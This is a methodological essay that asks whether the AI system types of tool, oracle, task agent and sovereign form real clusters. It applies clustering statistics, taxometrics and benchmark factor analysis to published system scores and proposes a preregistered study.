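AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, scores 1 for efficacy because it affects nothing outside a game. ChatGPT-3.5, the plain chat version, influences the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a browser and call other programs. Waymo, a self-driving car, scores 4 for efficacy because it moves among real pedestrians, and 2 for generality because it only drives.

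Because these systems are old, the scores can illustrate the method but aren't evidence about AI in 2026. The two language models date from 2022 and 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The units are at least consistent, because each column describes a system rather than a set of weights.

### A tie at the first join

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-sided figure but don't calculate distances or trees. This report calculates both from their scores. Claude and Waymo, for instance, differ by 1 on autonomy, 1 on efficacy, 0 on goal complexity and 1 on generality, so the distance between them is 3.

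| | ChatGPT | Claude | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| ChatGPT | | 3 | 6 |
| Claude | | | 3 |

The procedure begins by joining the nearest pair, but two pairs are tied, because Claude is at a distance of 3 from both ChatGPT and Waymo. Squaring the differences, as in straight-line distance, doesn't break the tie, because Claude differs from each of them by one point on three scales.

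If ChatGPT and Claude join first, Waymo's distance from the pair is 4.5 (the average of 6 and 3) and AlphaGo's is 5.5 (the average of 5 and 6). Waymo joins next, and AlphaGo joins last at 6 (the average of 5, 6 and 7). If Claude and Waymo join first instead, ChatGPT joins next at 4.5 (the average of 3 and 6), and AlphaGo again joins last.

| Height of join | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
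| 3 | ChatGPT + Claude | Claude + Waymo |
| 4.5 | add Waymo | add ChatGPT |
| 6 | add AlphaGo | add AlphaGo |

The two trees use the same data and have joins at the same heights, but the first groups Claude with the other language model, while the second groups it with the other system that carries out errands it is given.

Weights show where the tie comes from. Let a, e, c and g be the weights on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Then

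d(ChatGPT, Claude) = a + e + c

d(Claude, Waymo) = a + e + g

Autonomy and efficacy add the same amount to Claude's distance from Waymo as to its distance from ChatGPT, so changing their weights cannot break the tie. Claude is closer to Waymo if goal complexity counts for more than generality, and closer to ChatGPT if it counts for less. Dropping generality puts Claude 2 from Waymo and 3 from ChatGPT, and dropping goal complexity instead reverses those distances.

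Changing the weight of generality while the other three scales keep a weight of 1 produces three different trees.

| Weight of generality | Resulting tree |
|---|---|
| Less than 2/3 | Two pairs: AlphaGo + ChatGPT, and Claude + Waymo |
| Between 2/3 and 1 | Claude + Waymo, then ChatGPT, then AlphaGo |
| More than 1 | ChatGPT + Claude, then Waymo, then AlphaGo |

Equal weights fall exactly on the boundary between the last two rows. Weighting everything equally was supposed to keep the taxonomist's opinions out, but with these scores it doesn't settle the grouping, so the taxonomist still has to decide how much generality should count.

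A single debatable score influences the tree as much as the weights do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, the level at which a system can break a complex goal into subgoals, but in explaining the score they say the system lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough. Another judge could reasonably give it a 2. ChatGPT would then be at a distance of 4 from both Claude and AlphaGo, and the tree would again consist of two pairs, with Claude and Waymo joining at 3, AlphaGo and ChatGPT at 4, and the pairs at 6.

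A pheneticist would say that four characters are far too few, and Sokal used 122 for his bees. Average linkage also produces a tree from any table, even one of random numbers, so we need separate tests to tell a good tree from a worthless one. But a longer table would still have the problem of weights, because someone has to choose the characters, and including five related to generality has much the same effect as giving one such character five times the weight.

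### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general version of this complaint in 1972. He argued that two things are similar only in some respect, and that overall similarity means nothing until somebody says which respects are important. Importance, he thought, was "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin later illustrated the point with plums and lawnmowers, which share as many properties as anyone cares to list: both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and neither can hear well.

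Counting every respect in which things can be similar doesn't remove the need to choose among them, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The proof counts predicates, where a predicate is anything that may be true or false of an object. Given n distinct objects, we identify each predicate with the set of objects it is true of. Each object is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible predicates. If a predicate is true of two particular objects, both must be in its set, while each of the other n − 2 objects may be in or out. Any two objects therefore share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

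With four systems there are 16 predicates, and every pair of systems shares exactly four of them. Claude and Waymo, for example, share the predicate true of only those two, the two predicates true of them and exactly one other system, and the predicate true of all four systems.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores supply a predicate for each of the six pairs.

| Pair | True of these two systems only |
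|---|---|
| AlphaGo and ChatGPT | Goal complexity below 4 |
| AlphaGo and Claude | Autonomy of exactly 3 |
| AlphaGo and Waymo | Generality below 3 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | Generality of exactly 3 |
| ChatGPT and Waymo | An even score for efficacy |
| Claude and Waymo | Goal complexity of exactly 4 |

Most people would think an even score for efficacy too silly to count as a similarity, and leaving it out is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem also shows that some systems resemble each other more than others only because somebody has ruled out certain predicates or given them less weight. A classification by similarity can therefore be no better than the reasons for those choices.

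### The pheneticists' reply, and Mayr's

On Sterner's account, Sokal and Sneath thought of characters as a sample from a much larger population of traits, which the genome ultimately contained. They never meant to count every conceivable predicate, and would leave out the even efficacy score because it isn't a trait of anything. A small sample can mislead, but larger samples should give more stable classifications. Two taxonomists who start with different characters should therefore reach the same classification once each has measured enough of them, and if they do, the choice of particular characters no longer matters.

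This answer is reasonable for bees but much weaker for AI systems, because it isn't clear what larger population their characters would be a sample of. A model's weights may look like a genome, but a chat window and a coding assistant that run on the same weights would then be at distance zero, although one is an oracle and the other a task agent. If the population also included the code around the model, someone would have to decide how many characters a command line counts as against billions of weights. Behaviour is perhaps the best candidate. A researcher could give every system thousands of requests and record what it does. More requests would presumably produce more stable distances, but only for requests of that sort. Claude would be close to ChatGPT if most of the requests were trivia questions, but further away if most were errands.

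According to *Two kinds of natural classification, and hybrid classifications*, the evolutionary taxonomist Ernst Mayr agreed with the pheneticists that organisms should be grouped by similarity, but disagreed about which similarities to measure. He thought that theory should guide the choice, and that classification without theory was an illusion. The pheneticists wanted classification to come first and provide the foundation for later theorizing, as Wilkins explains in *The philosophy of classification* (2007), an essay on his blog Evolving Thoughts.

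Mayr seems to be right that the choice needs a theory, but in AI, different theories support weighting different characters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect goal complexity with how hard it is to check that a system is doing what people want, and generality with how much human labour it could replace. Someone worried about losing control of AI would have a reason to give more weight to goal complexity, which would group Claude with Waymo. An economist studying jobs would have a reason to give more weight to generality, which would group Claude with ChatGPT, and neither would be mistaken. Mayr could appeal to evolution as the one process that had produced all the organisms he was sorting. AI safety has several partial theories of what makes a system dangerous, but none has the standing that evolution has in biology.

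### Which characters would bring out the four types?

We can easily find characters that recover tools, oracles, task agents and sovereigns, because we can take them from the definitions. Suppose we score each system 1 or 0 on whether its makers avoided giving it goals, whether it only answers questions, whether it waits after each command, and whether its goals are broad. A pure tool scores 1,0,0,0, a pure oracle 0,1,0,0, a pure task agent 0,0,1,0 and a pure sovereign 0,0,0,1. Systems of the same type then have identical scores, and systems of different types differ on two characters. Clustering returns four perfect groups, but we learn nothing from them because we chose characters that already define the types.

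Even this method fails for most systems, because they aren't pure. Google Maps, which qualifies as both a tool and an oracle, scores at least 1,1,0,0, so it is at distance 1 from both the pure tool and the pure oracle, another tie. If it also counts as waiting after each request, it is at distance 2 from the pure tool, the pure oracle and the pure task agent.

A more serious attempt would use characters that don't follow from the definitions. The rule against redundant characters helps here. The zoologist A. J. Cain and the anthropologist G. A. Harrison, who arrived at phenetics independently, accepted any characters that were not correlated by necessity. An oracle can't send email, delete files, buy train tickets or click on buttons, because by definition it only answers questions. If a researcher entered all four as separate characters, oracles would form a tight cluster because the same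 fact had been counted four times. Many other features don't follow from the definitions, such as whether a system keeps notes between sessions, how often it invents facts, what it costs to run, and how easily a hostile web page can mislead it. If oracles turned out to be alike in several of these, and unlike task agents, that would be evidence of a real group.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales differ in how closely they match the definitions of the four types. Efficacy nearly restates the definition of an oracle, since in a mediated environment the system can affect the physical world only through people. Autonomy relates to how long a system can go without orders, which helps to separate task agents from sovereigns. The highest level of goal complexity nearly describes a sovereign. Generality is unrelated to any of the four types, since an oracle, for example, may know about everything or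 only about train times.

This helps explain the tree with two pairs, which puts AlphaGo with ChatGPT and Claude with Waymo. That tree appears only when generality counts for less than two-thirds as much as the other scales, or when we lower ChatGPT's score for goal complexity. It resembles a division between oracles and task agents, if AlphaGo counts as an oracle that answers the question of where to move. But generality is the only scale independent of the types. The others overlap with the types' definitions, so we should expect them to produce something like the types.

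Even that match is doubtful, because AlphaGo could equally be classed as a task agent whose limited command is to win one game of Go. The task agents would then be AlphaGo, Claude and Waymo, leaving ChatGPT on its own, and none of the trees above contains that group of three. These four systems also could not have provided much evidence about tools or sovereigns. Waymo is the closest to a sovereign, but its passenger chooses where it goes.

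Wilkins mentions that the eighteenth-century botanist Michel Adanson wanted to classify by many characters, while Linnaeus used only one. The four types follow Linnaeus's method, because each has a single criterion. Adanson's approach would support the types if many independent characters divided AI systems in the same way, but testing that requires a much longer table than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

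### Could the AI Agent Index supply the characters?

The nearest thing to such a table is the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents that people can buy or use. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), documents 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025, with 45 fields of information about each. The fields cover the product, the company, the technical design, the system's autonomy and the controls on it, its behaviour online, and its safety. The annotators relied on public documents and some correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments.

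The Index can't show whether there is a gap between oracles and task agents, whatever statistical method is used, because it excludes pure oracles. A system qualifies only if it can work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a high-level goal, change things on a computer, and handle a variety of tasks. Pure oracles don't meet the third condition.

Staufer and colleagues reasonably set these conditions because they wanted to study the most influential agents, but as a result several of the characters that might separate the types hardly vary in their table. A system that just answers questions can appear in the Index only as one mode of a larger product. Claude Code, for example, behaves much like a simple chatbot in its planning mode, but can take many steps without approval when the user allows it.

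Such products are also hard to code as numbers. The Index rates autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user can only watch, and most products get a range. Claude Code is rated L1 to L4 and the web browser Perplexity Comet L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate office work, are rated L1 to L3 while a customer is designing them and L5 once they run on automatic triggers. Breeze gets the same score as Comet if we use each product's highest level, but the same score as Claude Code, three points below Comet, if we use the lowest. The annotators' policy is to describe the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, which favours using the highest level. This convention is reasonable, but the systems themselves don't require it.

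Equal weighting would cause a different problem by pulling products together just because they have the same maker. Eight of the 45 fields describe the company, including its name, legal form, place of incorporation and whether it has a parent company. The AI Agent Index website lists five OpenAI products: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Codex and Agent Builder. They include chat products, a browser and a kit for building office agents, but they agree on most of those eight fields. Cain and Harrison's rule would help, because much of the company information follows from the maker's name and should count only once.

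The safety fields are the most interesting here because few of them follow from the definitions of the types. They cover the barriers around a system, outside tests of it, and known incidents, among other things. They also have the most gaps. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the table's 1,350 entries, and 135 of those 227 are among the 240 safety entries. The share of safety entries with no public information is 66% for agents sold to businesses, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. If a researcher coded "none found" as a value, the systems would cluster partly by how much their makers publish.

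About a dozen fields still look usable. They include what a system can observe, what it can act on, how its memory works, which actions need approval, how a user can stop it and whether it runs in an isolated environment. They might help distinguish task agents from sovereigns, because the Index contains systems on either side of at least one criterion, whether a system waits for commands. Three of the chat products carry out one set of actions and wait for the next prompt. Six of the business platforms can run agents that start work without a command, when an email arrives or a database changes. But an agent that files invoices, for example, doesn't have the broad goals of a sovereign.

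Staufer and colleagues instead group the 30 products by how people use them, into 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. This grouping correlates with some other features. Twelve of the 13 business platforms support a common standard for connecting models to tools, compared with 8 of the other 17 products. The browser agents generally run with more autonomy than the chat products, although nothing in the definition of a browser agent requires that. The three categories therefore have a little of the independent support that the four types lack, though it comes from only 30 products. Testing the four types in the same way would require scoring the systems that the Index was designed to leave out, such as route planners and chatbots without tools, on the same dozen fields.

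## How can a real cluster be told from an imposed one?

Even a table that covered route planners, chatbots and trading systems wouldn't settle the question by itself, because clustering programs find clusters in any data. With k-means, one of the most popular, the user chooses a number k, and the program searches for the k groups whose members lie closest to their group's average. A user who chooses four gets four groups, whether the systems form four dense clumps, form two clumps or are spread evenly.

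Suppose eight systems score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on some character, and another eight score 1, 2, 3, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14. When set to find two groups, k-means divides both sets after the fourth system, but only the second set has a gap there. Statisticians have several ways to tell the two cases apart, most of which work only when combined with a null model, which is simulated data without clusters.

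### Compact groups and gaps

The statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette in 1987. It measures how much closer a system is to its own group than to the nearest other group. Let a be the system's average distance from the other members of its group, and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the system is well inside its group, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. In the even set, the system that scores 4 has a = 2 and b = 2.5, so s = 0.2. In the set with a gap, b rises to 8.5 and s to 0.76. The average silhouette over all eight systems is 0.54 for the even set and 0.83 for the set with a gap.

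The gap raises the silhouette, but the even set also scores well. A common rule of thumb accepts an average above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure, so the even set passes even though it has no structure. The silhouette also can't give "no clusters" as a result, because calculating b requires at least two groups.

Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie dealt with both problems in 2001 by building a null model into their gap statistic. Let W(k) be the sum of the squared distances between the systems and their group averages when there are k groups. W(k) falls as k rises, even in structureless data, so the size of the fall means little until we know how far it would have fallen anyway. The researcher therefore scatters simulated systems evenly over the same range, clusters them, repeats this many times, and calculates

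Gap(k) = average of log W(k) in the simulated data − log W(k) in the real data

The best number of clusters, which can be 1, is the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus a margin for simulation error.

In the even set, going from one group to two reduces W from 42 to 10, a factor of 4.2. In the set with a gap, W falls from 210 to 10, a factor of 21. For a large sample spread evenly over a range, W would fall by a factor of 4. For a small random sample, it would usually fall by somewhat more, because small samples always bunch by chance. Only the set with a gap has a much larger drop than this.

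The dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, looks for more than one peak in a single measurement. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of systems that score x or less, and let F be the corresponding curve for some distribution with a single peak. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves, after we have chosen the F that makes this distance as small as possible:

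dip = min over F of max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

The even set has a dip of 0.0625, the smallest possible for eight systems. The other set has a dip of 0.175. The dip for two equal groups approaches the maximum of 0.25 as the gap between them widens. The tester then checks how often random samples from an even spread produce a dip at least as large as the one observed.

A large dip is good evidence of a gap, but a small one doesn't show that there is only one kind. Two bell curves of the same size and width merge into a single peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Adult heights, for example, have one peak, although men and women differ in average height. The test also needs a fairly fine scale. An autonomy rating from L1 to L5 gives every system one of only five values, which look like five peaks. A measurement such as the number of minutes a system runs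 between instructions would be better.

### Stability and fit

If a cluster is real, it should survive small changes to the data. To test this, a researcher draws a new sample at random from the systems in the table, clusters it again, and looks for the group that best matches the original. The usual measure of the match is the Jaccard coefficient:

J(A, B) = (number of systems in both A and B) / (number in at least one of them)

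Suppose a cluster has four systems, and clustering a new sample of the data groups three of them with one other system. The two clusters share three of the five systems found in either, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 3/5. Statisticians often require J to average at least 0.75 over a hundred or more samples before they call a cluster stable.

The researcher can also leave out characters. The tree of AlphaGo, ChatGPT, Claude and Waymo does badly on this version of the test, because Claude's place in it depends on which scale the researcher leaves out.

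But a division can be stable without being real. If we remove any one of the eight evenly spaced systems, dividing the rest between 4 and 5 is still the best split, or tied for best, because k-means always splits evenly spaced points near the middle. So we also have to compare a division's stability with the stability expected under a null model.

The cophenetic correlation, which Robert Sokal and F. James Rohlf proposed in 1962, measures how well a tree fits the data. The cophenetic distance between two systems is the height at which the tree first joins them. If the tree fits well, these heights should rise and fall with the original distances between systems. The two rival trees differ in whether Claude joins ChatGPT or Waymo first.

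| Pair | Original distance | Height, Claude with ChatGPT | Height, Claude with Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, ChatGPT | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AlphaGo, Claude | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AlphaGo, Waymo | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| ChatGPT, Claude | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT, Waymo | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude, Waymo | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

Every column of numbers averages 5. For either tree, the products of the deviations from 5 add up to 7.5, the squared deviations of the original distances to 14, and those of the heights to 7.5. The correlation is therefore

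r = 7.5 / √(14 × 7.5) ≈ 0.73

for both trees, so fit can't choose between them. Nor is 0.73 impressive. Four systems that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 have no clusters, yet the tree that pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 has a cophenetic correlation of 0.63.

### Four types from a cut at 6

In one published typology of AI agents, a system's type can depend heavily on where the cutoff between low and high scores is set. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Christopher Wissuchek and Patrick Zschech add up eight scores in two groups of four. Knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and attention to norms make up "cognitive agency". Perception, interaction with the environment, mode of operation and use of context make up "environmental agency". Each total ranges from 0 to 12, and 6 or more counts as high. A system low on both is a simple agent, one high only on cognitive agency is a research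 agent, one high only on environmental agency is a task agent (not in Bostrom's sense), and one high on both is a complex agent.

They applied the scheme to four products as of February 2025: Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Copilot Agents, and OpenAI's Deep Research and Operator. They used only the cut at 6. The other two rows are new calculations from their scores, shown in brackets with the cognitive total first.

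| Cut | Copilot Chat (4, 2) | Deep Research (7, 3) | Copilot Agents (5, 6) | Operator (8, 6) | Types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Simple | Research | Complex | Complex | 3 |
| 6 | Simple | Research | Task | Complex | 4 |
| 7 | Simple | Research | Simple | Research | 2 |

Six is a natural cutoff because it is the midpoint of the scale, and it is the only whole number that puts each product in a different type. The scores have no gap at six, since Copilot Agents and Operator both score exactly six for environmental agency. Copilot Agents are one point below six for cognitive agency, and one more point for self-improvement would make them complex agents. Self-improvement was one of the scores that Wissuchek and Zschech found hard to assess from public information, and they made informed estimates where information was lacking.

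The eight separate scores can also test the older types. Copilot Chat and Deep Research only answer, so they are oracles, while Copilot Agents and Operator are closest to task agents in Bostrom's sense. Adding up the differences on all eight scales, as for AlphaGo and the others, gives these distances:

| | Deep Research | Copilot Agents | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | 4 | 5 | 8 |
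| Deep Research | | 5 | 4 |
| Copilot Agents | | | 5 |

Deep Research, an oracle, is halfway between the other oracle and Operator, while Copilot Agents are equally far from all three. Dividing the four products into oracles and task agents gives an average silhouette of 0.17, which is very weak. Dividing them by maker, Microsoft or OpenAI, also gives 0.17. On these scores, a product's type predicts its other features no better than its maker does.

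Four products are too few to count against the types. Wissuchek and Zschech present their four types as one way to simplify a longer scheme, not as discoveries, and acknowledge that defining the dimensions was partly subjective. They also used Deep Research to try out the typology on 43 systems and to suggest the score for attention to norms, before they classified Deep Research itself.

### Three reasonable conditions that conflict

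One might hope for a clustering method that needed no such choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can meet even three modest conditions together. He considers any function f that takes the distances d between a set of things and returns a division of them into clusters. The conditions are:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number λ changes nothing, so f(λd) = f(d). Switching from miles to kilometres shouldn't create new clusters.
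- Richness: for every possible division, there are some distances that produce it.
- Consistency: if distances within the clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, f returns the same clusters as before.

By richness, some set of distances d₁ puts every system in its own cluster, and another set d₂ groups the systems into, say, two pairs. If we multiply all the distances in d₂ by a large enough number, each will exceed its counterpart in d₁. By scale invariance, the systems still form two pairs. But we could also get these distances by starting from d₁ and moving its one-member clusters farther apart, so by consistency every system must still be in its own cluster. The systems can't be grouped both ways, so the three conditions conflict.

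Any two of the conditions can be met together, and familiar methods each meet two and fail the third. A program that repeatedly joins the nearest clusters lacks richness if it stops when k clusters remain, because it can never return any other number. If it stops once the nearest clusters are more than a fixed distance apart, the result depends on the units. If the cutoff is a fixed fraction of the largest distance, the program violates consistency, because stretching the largest distance raises the cutoff and can merge clusters that were separate.

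In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ackerman and Ben-David replied that the trouble comes from asking for a function that selects the best clustering. They draw six clusters and then move them, in a way the consistency condition allows, into three widely separated groups. The division into six is no worse than before, but the division into three has improved, so a sensible method ought to change its answer, which the consistency condition forbids.

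They therefore apply the conditions to a measure of how good a given division is. Consistency now requires only that a division's quality doesn't fall when its clusters tighten and move apart, even if other divisions improve more. They prove that the three conditions are then compatible by producing a measure that meets all of them. It uses one representative for each cluster and divides each system's distance from the nearest representative by its distance from the second nearest. The measure is the average of these ratios for the best choice of representatives, and a lower value means better clusters. It is 0.36 for the set of eight systems without the gap and 0.14 for the set with it.

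Ackerman and Ben-David seem right to reject the view, sometimes drawn from Kleinberg's theorem, that clustering is hopeless. The theorem does rule out a method that would find the true types of AI from a table of distances without any preference about what a cluster should be. Measures of quality can rank divisions, but they don't establish how good a division must be to count as real. A score of 0.36 means little until we know what data with no structure would score.

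### Can clustering find natural kinds?

The philosopher David Watson argued in 2023 that we learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms, "or something very much like them". Tom Sterkenburg disagreed, and Mollema (2024) recounts the exchange in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. Sterkenburg's main objection was that the algorithm itself contributes little, because somebody must first decide how to measure the distance between two things, and whether the algorithm finds natural kinds depends on that choice. He added that clustering has no clear criterion of success, and cited the impossibility result.

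Watson (2023) answered in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* that these choices are part of the algorithm. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, depends on similar choices, and an algorithm without them would hardly be an algorithm. He also proposed that successful clusters should be stable when the data change slightly and should generalize to new data. Mollema thinks both men go too far. An imperfect method can still help scientists approach the boundaries of a kind, which Sterkenburg seems to deny. But Watson's phrase "something very much like them" could cover almost any mental process, and people didn't arrive at the everyday word "water" by grouping samples of H₂O, since they use it for many liquids that contain a lot of other substances.

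The AI examples support Sterkenburg about distances, since the weight on generality decided whether Claude belonged with ChatGPT or with Waymo. They also support Watson's point that once somebody has chosen the distance, the data can still count against a cluster, as the gap statistic counts against dividing the even set. But Watson's two criteria, stability and generalization, aren't enough. The even set passes the stability test, and it would also pass the generalization test, because a fresh sample from the same even spread would divide near the same midpoint.

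Training a program to predict the four labels would not show that they mark real clusters. In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, Ward (2026) discusses studies of male and female brains and warns against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification. Suppose a program learned from labelled examples to tell oracles from task agents with 95% accuracy. It would have learned where people draw the line, just as a program could learn to tell tall books from short ones. Ward thinks some unsupervised methods, which receive no labels, may help identify kinds if researchers use them cautiously.

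In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), the statistician Christian Hennig (not Willi Hennig, who founded cladistics) doubts that any data set has one true clustering. He distinguishes realist aims, where researchers want to discover groups that exist whether or not anyone looks for them, from constructive aims, where they want to divide things up for a practical purpose. There is no clear boundary between the two aims. Marx thought that ownership of the means of production really divides society into classes, while other sociologists use classes as a convenient way to describe an inequality that has no sharp breaks.

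Hennig lists thirteen properties that people want from clusters and shows that some conflict. For example, when a ring of points surrounds a ball of points, most people see two clusters because there is empty space between them. Yet the two points farthest from each other are on opposite sides of the ring, so the ring fails if members of a cluster have to be close together. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) compares the methods on 42 real data sets and concludes that each has its own implicit definition of a cluster.

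Some clusterings are still better than others, but anyone who claims that the four types are real has to state in advance what sort of cluster they should form, and on which characters. Hennig also points out that a real category may not show up in a particular table of data. Men and women, for example, may give much the same answers to an attitude survey. So even if oracles and task agents failed to separate on price and memory, they might still separate on something else.

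### Type or continuum?

Psychologists have faced a similar problem for decades when using questionnaires to determine whether people with a diagnosis are a distinct type or simply have more of something everyone has. The psychologist Paul Meehl developed a family of methods for this called taxometrics, which can detect types that overlap too much for the dip test to find.

One of them, MAXCOV, needs at least three characters. Suppose that task agents and sovereigns really are separate types, and that sovereigns score higher on characters x, y and z. Suppose also that within each type the three are unrelated. The researcher sorts all the systems by x, cuts the list into slices, and calculates the covariance of y and z within each slice. If a share p of the systems in a slice are sovereigns, and the two types differ on average by D(y) and D(z), then

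cov(y, z) = p(1 − p) × D(y) × D(z)

Slices at the bottom contain only task agents, so y and z are unrelated there. In a mixed slice they are correlated, because the sovereigns are high on both. If the types differ by 2 points on each character and p is the share of sovereigns in a slice, the covariance is 0 at p = 0, 0.36 at p = 0.1, 1 at p = 0.5, and 0.36 at p = 0.9. It peaks where the types mix in equal numbers. If "task agent" and "sovereign" are only names for parts of a continuum, the covariance is roughly the same in every slice.

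Curves from real data are irregular, so researchers now simulate two datasets that match the real data, one with types and one without, and calculate which simulated curve is closer to the real one. In 2020 Nick Haslam and colleagues combined 317 such findings, mostly about personality and mental disorder, and results that favoured a continuum outnumbered those that favoured a type by five to one. Many of the supposed types had familiar names and long histories, as the four types of AI do on a smaller scale.

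Nobody seems to have applied taxometrics to tools, oracles, task agents and sovereigns. Anyone who did would need to be careful with the method's assumption that characters are unrelated within a type. Products from one company often share a memory system, a safety policy and a price list, so those features would be correlated even within a single type, such as task agents.

### What benchmark scores can and can't show

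Researchers have done much related work on AI models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. They mostly use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Parallel analysis provides a null model for this method by keeping a factor only if it accounts for more variation than nearly all the factors found in random tables of the same size.

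*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, but the main tests use only the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores. Parallel analysis supported keeping a single factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

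Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, so they come closer than the rest to measuring what separates a task agent from an oracle. They did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu withheld each benchmark in turn and predicted it from the others, several factors predicted better than one with linear models, which fitted best. With models based on decision trees, one factor predicted better. Zhu concludes that the benchmarks contain more than one dimension, but that the economic ones don't have a dimension to themselves.

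The large factor partly reflects time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15 that Zhu had set as a threshold in advance, and Zhu reports this as a failure.

Other studies also find one large factor, but not all of them provide independent support. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but uses data from the same firm. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews older results, including a study of 29 models that found three factors. Zhu mentions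 another study that found eight among 60 models, using a looser rule for keeping factors. The number of factors, like the number of clusters, depends partly on when the researcher decides to stop adding more.

Behaviour looks less uniform than capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that a single factor fits badly but three fit well. One of the three is how strictly a model refuses requests. Another is truthfulness, which is almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 systems on benchmarks of agent safety. The leading component accounted for 41% to 49% of the variation, depending on the method, but parallel analysis on the ranked scores kept no factors, so the paper does not claim a general safety trait.

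None of this shows directly whether the four types are real, because factor analysis groups tests and the types are meant to be groups of systems. If several tests ranked the systems in the same order, both sets of eight systems would yield a single factor, although only one set has a gap. Benchmarks also measure how capable a model is, and a system's type can't be determined from its model or that model's capability.

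The results do matter for the choice of characters. If many of the characters in a table actually measure capability, the main division will be between strong and weak systems, or between new and old ones. A fair test of the types would have to remove that effect first.

### A study that could settle it

Nobody has done the study proposed here. Its thresholds come partly from common conventions and partly from judgement, and the researcher should publish them before collecting data.

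The unit of study would be a deployed system in its default configuration. The researcher would draw systems at random from lists compiled by others without the four types in mind, such as app stores, catalogues of business software, and registers of industrial robots and driverless vehicles. Choosing fifty clear oracles and fifty clear sovereigns would leave out everything in between and so create the gap that the study is meant to test for. Where several products share a maker and a model, the researcher would keep one at random, so that a group of similar products from one company isn't mistaken for a type.

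Each system would be scored on about twenty characters that don't follow from the definitions of the types. Some of these characters would come from the usable fields of the AI Agent Index, and others from direct tests of accuracy, cost and security. All the scores would then be adjusted for release date and general capability.

Scoring has to be blind. Two people would score each system from records with its name and maker removed, without knowing its type, and the study would drop any character on which the scorers often disagreed. A separate panel would assign types from the definitions alone, without seeing the scores, and could give a system more than one type. If the panel couldn't agree about most systems, the study should stop, because it would have no classification to compare with the clusters.

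For the null model, the researcher would simulate 1,000 tables. Each would keep the real table's range of values for every character and the correlations between characters, but its systems would form one continuous cloud. This is stricter than scattering points evenly, because correlated characters stretch a cloud into a long shape that is easy to split in two. The real table would pass if its best average silhouette was higher than those of at least 990 simulated tables. Each cluster would also need an average Jaccard coefficient of at least 0.75 when the researcher resampled the systems, and again when they dropped half the characters at random. In both tests, it would also have to be more stable than clusters from the null model.

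Real clusters might not match the four types, so the study also needs to measure how well the clusters agree with the panel's labels. The adjusted Rand index is suitable because it is 1 when two groupings match perfectly and averages 0 when they match only by chance. A threshold of 0.7 would allow for some borderline systems.

The rarest type determines the sample size. Taxometric researchers usually want at least 300 cases, with about 50 in the smaller group. If sovereigns make up 5% of deployed systems, a sample would need 1,000 systems to include about 50 of them. Scoring each system on twenty characters would produce 20,000 entries, about fifteen times as many as in the AI Agent Index. AI systems could do much of the scoring, as Deep Research did for 43 systems, while people checked a random portion. Before starting, the researcher should simulate data containing four overlapping clusters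 and confirm that the tests find them at least 80% of the time. Otherwise, failing to find the types in real data would be very weak evidence that they don't exist.

The systems might well form some clusters, but fewer than four. Systems that only answer could separate from systems that act, while task agents and sovereigns varied continuously, as Bostrom's remark about the fine line between them suggests. That would be evidence for two kinds, with "task agent" and "sovereign" naming parts of one of them. If all the systems formed a single cluster, a defender of the types could still propose other characters, but would have to name them before seeing the scores.

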